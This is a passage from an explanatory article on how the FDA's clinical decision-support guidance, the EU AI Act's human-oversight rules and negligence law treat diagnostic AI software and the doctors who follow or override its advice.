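The condition concerns what the developer intends, not what doctors do. In an earlier draft of the guidance, FDA reasoned that a practitioner who can't evaluate the basis of a recommendation must be relying primarily on the recommendation. That is right, but a doctor who can evaluate the basis may still not do so. In the current guidance, FDA says only that some developers may need to test whether their design works for users.

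Urgency can change whether FDA counts the same software as a device. FDA considers a doctor with an urgent decision unlikely to have time for an independent review, and notes that automation bias increases under such pressure. The Leeds program would therefore probably be a device, because a surgeon may have to decide within hours whether to operate. FDA also classes software as a device if it raises an alarm for sepsis or identifies possible heart attacks from ECG reports and blood tests. Government oversight makes most sense in such cases, where the doctor is least able to check the software. But a doctor with a full waiting room may also lack time to check it when the decision is not urgent.

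### From the 2022 guidance to the current version

The FDA published revised guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it on 29 January with the current version, which corrects some leftover wording about urgent decisions. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) compares the January revision with the 2022 version.

| Type of software | 2022 guidance | Current guidance |
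|---|---|---|
| Gives a risk score or probability for a specific disease | A device, because it fails the third condition | FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for some scores, such as one for future heart disease; a prediction for the next 24 hours is still a device |
| Gives a single recommendation | A device; the software had to offer a list or complete information | FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions |
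| Supports an urgent decision | A device, because it fails the third condition | Still a device, now mainly because it fails the fourth condition |

Under the 2022 guidance, the jaundice program could have listed hepatitis, tumour and drug jaundice in order of probability, but adding the figures 48%, 38% and 9% would have made it a device. This discouraged developers from including the figures, which a doctor needs to see that the first two diseases are close in probability. The rule on single recommendations also seemed to require a list of options even when only one was appropriate, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

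FDA still holds that software giving a specific diagnosis fails the third condition. It has said only that it does not intend to enforce the rules in certain cases, and Gonzalez and Newberger point out that it could withdraw this leniency. FDA also has not defined when a single recommendation is "clinically appropriate", or how far ahead a risk score must predict to avoid regulation.

FDA's examples allow a program to give a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". Calibration matters here because a badly calibrated program may treat alternatives as improbable when they are not. By its own figures, the King's program would have met this condition whenever it called a diagnosis "certain". A developer who relies on FDA's leniency does not have to prove to the agency that the program's probabilities are accurate before selling it. Gonzalez and Newberger support lighter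 rules for low-risk software but worry about risk scores and likely diagnoses that nobody has properly validated.

The guidance also contains little about language models. In August 2026 FDA published a non-binding discussion paper on them, which Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes. FDA's paper proposes judging risk by how far the software acts or directs action, and by the harm an error could cause. Software under continuous clinician supervision would count as less risky than software acting alone. Developers would first test a model's medical knowledge and safety, much as examiners test doctors, and then show that it works in realistic clinical conditions.

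### Oversight under the European AI Act

In the United States, software can be exempt from device regulation if a doctor can review its advice. The European Union's AI Act instead requires human oversight of software that it regulates as "high-risk". Under Article 14, companies must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. Overseers must be able to understand the system, intervene and override it, among other things, according to INNOQ's *Article 14*.

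The article mentions automation bias, and the company supplying the system must help overseers stay aware that they may rely on it too much. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes an asymmetric division of responsibility between the companies that provide these systems and the organisations that use them. This matters in medicine because doctors need enough time to act on a software company's warning, and only the hospital can give them that time.

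An AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if device law requires a notified body (an independent organisation that certifies products) to assess it. The 2026 Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act, postponed the high-risk rules:

| Type of high-risk system | Date the rules apply |
|---|---|
| Separate uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
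| AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The second date gives medical device manufacturers an extra year, according to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026). The Omnibus also limits some of the Act's requirements where device law already gives equal or better protection. The European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to set out the details, so it is not yet clear how much Article 14 will add for a diagnostic program.

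Changes to device law could also reduce the number of programs that the duty covers. In December 2025 the Commission proposed lower risk classes for some software. A program that no longer needed a notified body would stop being high-risk by this route. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on the reform on 3 December 2026. The committee wants to remove requirements that appear in both laws, but it also wants health institutions to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices.

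*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses two ways of testing whether a system meets the oversight duty. A checklist takes little work and could confirm that the software has a warning and an override button. An experiment takes more work but can measure whether the oversight is effective. For a diagnostic program, researchers could plant errors in its advice and count how many the doctors catch, much as in the automation bias trial in Pakistan. That trial's results suggest that a system could pass the checklist while its users missed many of its mistakes.

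### Liability for following or overriding advice

Device rules mostly determine what a company may sell. Whether an injured patient gets compensation usually depends on the law of negligence, under which someone is liable if they owed the patient a duty of care, fell below the expected standard and so caused the harm. A doctor is therefore not automatically negligent for following advice that turns out to be wrong, or for rejecting advice that was correct.

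In practice, doctors fear blame both for rejecting a computer's advice and for following it. In a paper described by Phillips (2026) in *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*, Medical Protection, an organisation that defends doctors against claims, warns that a doctor who rejects sound advice could face an allegation of negligence, while one who follows bad advice could become a "liability sink", the obvious target for a claim. Medical Protection has an interest in limiting its members' liability, but some experimental evidence supports its warning about rejecting sound advice.

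*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports an experiment with mock jurors, led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University. In one case, a radiologist missed bleeding in the brain on a scan, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, a radiologist missed a lung cancer, and the patient died. When an AI system had flagged what the radiologist missed, 72.9% of jurors sided with the plaintiff in the brain bleeding case and 78.7% in the lung cancer case. Both percentages were higher than when the AI system had agreed with the radiologist.

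A radiologist who made a mistake was therefore safer if the software had made it too. If real juries behave the same way, doctors have a legal reason to agree with a program even when their own judgement differs, which undermines the independence that the Cures Act depends on. A doctor who agrees with a false alarm usually only puts the patient through another scan, but one who rejects a correct alarm can be sued. Bernstein worries that doctors will order unnecessary tests to protect themselves.

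Jurors who were told how often the AI system was wrong were less likely to side against the radiologist. This information matters because a jury sees only the case that ended badly. Most of the sepsis alerts at Michigan were false, but a patient would have no reason to sue over one that a doctor had correctly ignored. The experiment is weaker evidence about doctors who follow bad advice, because it involved radiologists who missed a disease rather than doctors who treated one that a program had wrongly diagnosed.

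Software companies can use the doctor's final say as a defence. In *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (2026), Bettelheim describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama involving a screening tool for heart abnormalities, in which the developer was not liable because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. One case in one state does not settle the law, and Bettelheim also quotes Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, who says American courts are increasingly holding AI companies responsible for what their systems do.

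For now, health care providers are the liable party in most American states, according to Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI, quoted in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026). Medical Protection complains of a gap in product liability law in England and Wales. Under that law, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product without having been negligent, but courts have held that software is not a "product" under the relevant Act, so a patient harmed by a stand-alone program generally has to prove negligence. The EU is extending its product liability law to cover AI.

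### Blame without the means to check

Doctors' organisations object that these rules leave doctors responsible for advice they have neither the time nor the information to check. The American Medical Association gives the example of a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, where the doctor may be unable to verify which data the program used. In November 2026 it called for laws to protect doctors when an AI product they used as intended harms a patient.

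FDA accepts part of this objection by not relying on the doctor's review when a decision is urgent. In its examples of other decisions, it assumes that the doctor has "sufficient time and training". The disclosure that FDA recommends would help with the lack of information, but reading it takes time. Bernstein and his colleagues found that double-checking an AI system's results could reduce a doctor's legal risk, but a hospital that buys software to save time may not give doctors time to do this.

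The counterargument is that a harmed patient needs someone who can explain the decision and pay compensation. Without the doctor's duty, the patient might have to prove what went wrong inside a program whose developer has disclaimed responsibility in its licence. This is a good reason not to protect doctors unless somebody else becomes liable. The American Medical Association's proposal partly addresses this concern. It would also require AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance, and would hold hospitals, insurers and vendors responsible for harmful errors when they require doctors to use a product.

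The reply does not justify holding the doctor responsible for everything. A doctor can reasonably be held responsible for ignoring a finding or failing to examine the patient. He has much less control over how many patients he sees in an hour, which the hospital decides, or over whether the developer tested the program on patients like his. Phillips, describing the views of the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which advises on how English law applies to new technology, notes that negligence law is flexible enough for courts to examine each party's conduct separately. But a patient may need to sue several parties and obtain technical evidence from each, which is slower and more expensive than suing one doctor.

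A company can also accept liability for its own software. Doctronic, the company in Utah's prescription-renewal pilot, has taken out malpractice insurance, and Anderson says the state is considering shared liability.
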